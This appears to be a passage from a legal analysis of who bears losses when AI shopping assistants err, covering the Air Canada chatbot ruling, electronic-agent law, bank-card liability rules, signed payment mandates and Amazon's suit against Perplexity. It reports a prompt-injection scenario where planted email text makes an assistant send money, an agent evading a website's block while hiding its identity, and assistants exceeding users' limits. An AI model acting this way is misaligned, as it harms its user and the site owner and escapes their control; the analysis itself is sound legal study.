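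Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the claim. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

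The decision rests on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court. Still, its reasoning is close to that of apparent authority, since both doctrines protect outsiders who reasonably relied on what the principal presented to them.

It is less clear that a consumer should be responsible for her assistant's mistakes the way an airline is for its chatbot's. Air Canada could test its chatbot and correct its answers, while a traveller subscribes to an assistant that its maker can change overnight. But the traveller, not the airline, chose to use the assistant to shop. The maker is better placed than the traveller or the airline to prevent the mistake, but the airline may have no contract with the maker and will hold its customer responsible.

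### The American rules on electronic agents

American lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step. Kleinberger calls the term "oxymoronic" as used in a related model law, because a program can't be an agent.

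Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A traveller therefore can't avoid paying for the €430 ticket just by showing that she never saw the price. The Act's official comments call an electronic agent a tool and generally make its user responsible for the results. They add that programs may one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

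Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a woman wants two boxes of printer paper but types 20 on a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to catch the error. She can cancel the order if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the paper and hasn't used any of it. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

If she asks her assistant for two boxes and it orders 20, the section may notclearly apply, because it covers an error "made by the individual" and here the assistant made it. A court could treat the error as hers, since the assistant is her tool, but the section might still not help her, because most shops show a summary page before payment, which gives the buyer an opportunity to correct the order. An assistant that has misunderstood the request will read "20 boxes" on that page and confirm it.

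That leaves the general law of mistake, which depends heavily on whether the other side knew about the error. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this law to trading software. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had let software run by its customer B2C2 sell ether for about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Because programs had made the contracts, the court examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. It found that he hadn't known anyone would trade under such a mistake, so Quoine had no right to reverse the trades.

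Those programs followed fixed rules, so it made sense to ask what their programmer had in mind. The programmer of an AI assistant hasn't thought about buying printer paper. But it would still be useful to ask what a seller's web designers had in mind. If a shop designed its pages to exploit assistants that misread quantities, the designers' knowledge would be good evidence that the shop knew about the mistake.

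### Lending someone a bank card

Banks in the United States have a stricter rule for people who hand over the means of access to their accounts. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers. Section 1005.2(m) defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

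That resembles the intent rule, except when the consumer gave the person the card, code or other means of access. According to the official commentary, if that person "exceeds the authority given", the consumer is fully liable unless she has already told the bank that the person is no longer authorized to make transfers.

For example, a woman lends her brother her debit card and PIN so he can take out $50 for her, and he takes out $400. The table compares this with other ways of losing the same amount.

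| How the $400 leaves her account | What she bears |
|---|---|
| Her brother withdraws it, though she told him to take $50 | All of it |
| He withdraws it after she has told the bank that he may no longer use the card | Nothing |
| A thief steals the card, and she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it | At most $50 |
| A fraudster tricks her into handing over the card, and she reports it equally quickly | At most $50 |

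In the first row, the bank doesn't have to refund the withdrawal, because it saw the right card and PIN and nobody had told it about the $50 limit. Her brother still owes her the extra $350 if he kept it. As with Sam's batteries, the bank's right to treat the withdrawal as hers doesn't excuse him.

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the cardholder's liability at $50 when the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card, but not for charter flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for them. A federal appeals court held that the $50 cap didn't protect the company, because it had led fuel sellers to believe he could use the card by giving it to him.

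### Whether the lent-card rule reaches an assistant

The commentary on Regulation E gives a family member and a co-worker as examples and doesn't mention software. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the assistant itself can't take the brother's place. A bank that wants its customer to bear the loss can instead argue that the assistant is her tool, so she initiated the transfer herself, or that the company running the assistant is the person to whom she furnished her access. Under either argument, she is liable for an overpayment that the assistant makes by mistake.

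Her best answer to the second argument is that she never furnished anything to the company. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity's statement that its browser, Comet, stores customers' Amazon credentials only on their own devices. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. A bank could reply that she has given a company the use of her card if the company can make payments with it, even if it can't read the number. The bank's first argument also gets stronger the more control she keeps over her credentials.

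Prompt injection is a harder case. Suppose text planted in an email gets the assistant to send $400 to a stranger. The commentary protects a consumer when a fraudster obtains her access device. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, applied this to people tricked into sharing their account details, so a transfer the fraudster makes with those details is unauthorized. But someone who is tricked into sending the money herself generally doesn't get this protection.

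The stranger who planted the text never obtained the user's card or password, so the bank will compare the assistant to a customer who was fooled into paying. The user will say that the stranger initiated the transfer through her assistant, as a thief might with a stolen phone. Her comparison seems better, since she didn't know about the payment and the stranger chose the amount and the recipient. But the wording of the regulation doesn't settle the question, and she would be unwise to count on winning.

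Even the brother's sister could protect herself by calling the bank, but this may be harder with an assistant because the bank must be able to tell its transfers from hers. If the assistant uses her own login, the bank can do little with a message saying "stop accepting payments from my assistant". Disconnecting her account in the assistant's app may not notify the bank either, so she should tell the bank herself and cancel the card or token that the assistant holds. Better still, she should give the assistant a separate card with a low limit from the start, because the law will often make her bear losses up to that limit.

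Cheong's proposal to make the provider the legal agent would put the final loss on the company able to fix the software. The bank's position needn't change, because it could still charge the user's account and the user could then recover the money from the provider, as Rachael can from Sam. At present, the provider's terms of service may prevent this, so a user comparing assistants should read what each company promises to refund.

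### Showing the seller what the user allowed

Most of these disputes begin because the seller and the bank can't see the user's limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies, lets an assistant show them those limits. The user electronically signs records of her instructions, called mandates. Anyone can check the signature, and changing a single figure in a mandate makes its signature invalid.

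If the traveller is there to approve the purchase, it works roughly as follows:

1. The assistant finds a flight, and the airline sends back a signed offer with the exact contents and price.
2. The traveller sees the offer on her own device and approves it. The device signs a cart mandate covering exactly those contents.
3. The airline receives the cart mandate as proof of what she approved. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and her bank that an AI agent took part, and whether she was present.

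If she wants the assistant to buy while she is asleep, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. It might allow one economy ticket from Dublin to Lisbon, arriving on Monday, for no more than €400, and expire at midnight. The assistant can then buy a ticket that meets these conditions.

The narrow tokens and signed requests of the previous sections limit what the assistant can do. A mandate also gives outsiders evidence of what the user has authorised. An airline that has read the €400 limit can't reasonably believe that the assistant may pay €430, so the traveller has a good argument that the purchase doesn't bind her. Rachael failed to give her battery supplier such evidence.

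A signed mandate also protects the seller. If the traveller signs a cart mandate for a €390 ticket and later says that her assistant bought it without permission, the airline can produce her signature. That is fair if she read the offer, but people approve many things without reading them, and a signature doesn't show whether she did. Mandates could therefore leave users with losses that a bank might previously have refunded.

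An intent mandate also has the weaknesses of any other written limit. In the protocol's early version, it contained a description in ordinary language that the assistant wrote and the user confirmed, along with optional fields for things such as permitted sellers and refundability. Software can check a seller's name or an expiry time more easily than it can check whether a flight with a nineteen-hour layover fits "a cheap flight to my conference". A purchase can satisfy every signed condition even though the user would plausibly have refused it. In that case, the airline keeps the money, but the assistant has still overreached.

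Showing a seller the spending limit also reveals how much the buyer is prepared to pay. An airline that sees "no more than €400" might offer a €340 seat at €395. Where this matters, the limit should go to the bank or another intermediary that can refuse a larger payment without telling the seller what the limit is.

### Whether the user's right to use a website passes to the assistant

A seller may also refuse to deal with assistants, however well they document their limits. American courts considered a similar refusal in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it offered prizes to users who recruited friends, and its software sent invitations through the Facebook accounts of users who agreed. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses,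 but Power Ventures switched to others.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The users' permission was enough until Facebook sent its letter. The court compared Power Ventures to a man whose friend gives him the key to a safe deposit box. If the bank has banned him from the building for bringing a shotgun, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

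Amazon wanted the same result against Perplexity, whose Comet Assistant shops on Amazon inside the customer's browser. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes how Amazon blocked the browser's digital fingerprint, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, and Amazon sent a letter telling it to stop. Amazon sued in November 2025. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon alleged a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

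Perplexity defends the assistant as the customer's helper. Customer Experience Dive quotes its claim that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Perplexity also accuses Amazon of wanting to keep customers looking at its advertisements. Amazon says it objects to a poorer shopping experience, and that apps which buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's refusal to deal with them. Its examples are food delivery apps ordering from restaurants and online travel agencies booking with airlines.

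Neither comparison is quite right. A delivery app is a business that sells the restaurant's food to the public, so the restaurant reasonably wants a say in how it does so. Comet's user is already Amazon's customer and wants help with her own account, which is closer to sending an employee to the shop. But a shopkeeper can see the employee and ask him to leave. Amazon complains that Comet doesn't identify itself, which deprives Amazon of that choice. Even if users have a right to hire help, as Perplexity argues, that doesn't explain why Comet has to hide what it is.

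On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to bar Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. She reasoned, according to FindLaw, that Perplexity had entered the accounts with its users' permission but without Amazon's. By 17 March, the Ninth Circuit had put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

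On 4 August it cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool. The requests to Amazon came from the user's browser, never directly from Perplexity's servers. The person accessing Amazon's computers was therefore the user, who had authorization.

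| | *Power Ventures* | *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
|---|---|---|
| Did the users agree? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the website tell the company to stop? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the company evade a block? | Yes | Yes, according to Amazon |
| Who accessed the website? | Power Ventures | The user, with the assistant's help |
| Result under the hacking law | Power Ventures was liable | Amazon was unlikely to succeed |

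According to McCarthy, the court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent. The ACLU (2026) had warned the court that punishing automated tools would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

These are good reasons to keep a criminal law narrow, but the distinction between the two cases is weak. FindLaw notes that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. If software there works out where to click next, Perplexity plays a large part in what happens on Amazon's site, even though the request comes from the user's laptop.

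The distinction may also fail to protect other assistants. When one of OpenAI's Dots opens a shop's website from its cloud computer, the request presumably comes from a machine that the provider runs, which looks more like *Power Ventures*. The legality of the same request would then depend on where the browser runs, which would surprise the user. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each provider does, and to hold it responsible once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

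### What the ruling leaves to Amazon

The August ruling came at an early stage of the case and concerns only the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart. The court expressly left open other actions against Perplexity, such as tort claims. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

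Amazon took up the suggestion about terms of service. Constantin reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers communicated directly with Amazon's, the argument that only the user accessed them would lose its factual basis.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, which seems to conflict with Meta's statement that Muse can't see them. Both companies could be partly right if Meta stores the credentials where the model can't read them.

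Kleinberger advises against asking whether one person is another's agent in general, because the answer depends on the consequence at stake. In *Great Expectations*, Mr Jaggers brings Pip money from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry back Pip's thanks, so he is an agent for one purpose but not the other. An assistant's position on Amazon is similarly mixed. Its visit counts as the user's under the hacking law, but the user may have promised in the contract not to visit through an assistant.

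If that promise is valid, she may shop on Amazon by hand but not through an assistant, so even the full-authority rule gives the assistant no right to use the site. Goldman warns that if websites can rely on such terms, people could incur serious liability on any site whose terms they haven't read. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly. Competition authorities may eventually have to decide how far a dominant retailer can exclude assistants that show customers fewer advertisements.

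The dispute could also lead Amazon to close the user's account, which holds her order history, subscriptions and perhaps years of digital books. Few people who ask for printer paper mean to risk that. An assistant that meets Amazon's notice should stop, explain the notice to her and offer to find the paper elsewhere. Changing its fingerprint to get past the block would be overreach, unless she knew the risk and told it to go ahead. Even then, the assistant's maker might have good reason to refuse.
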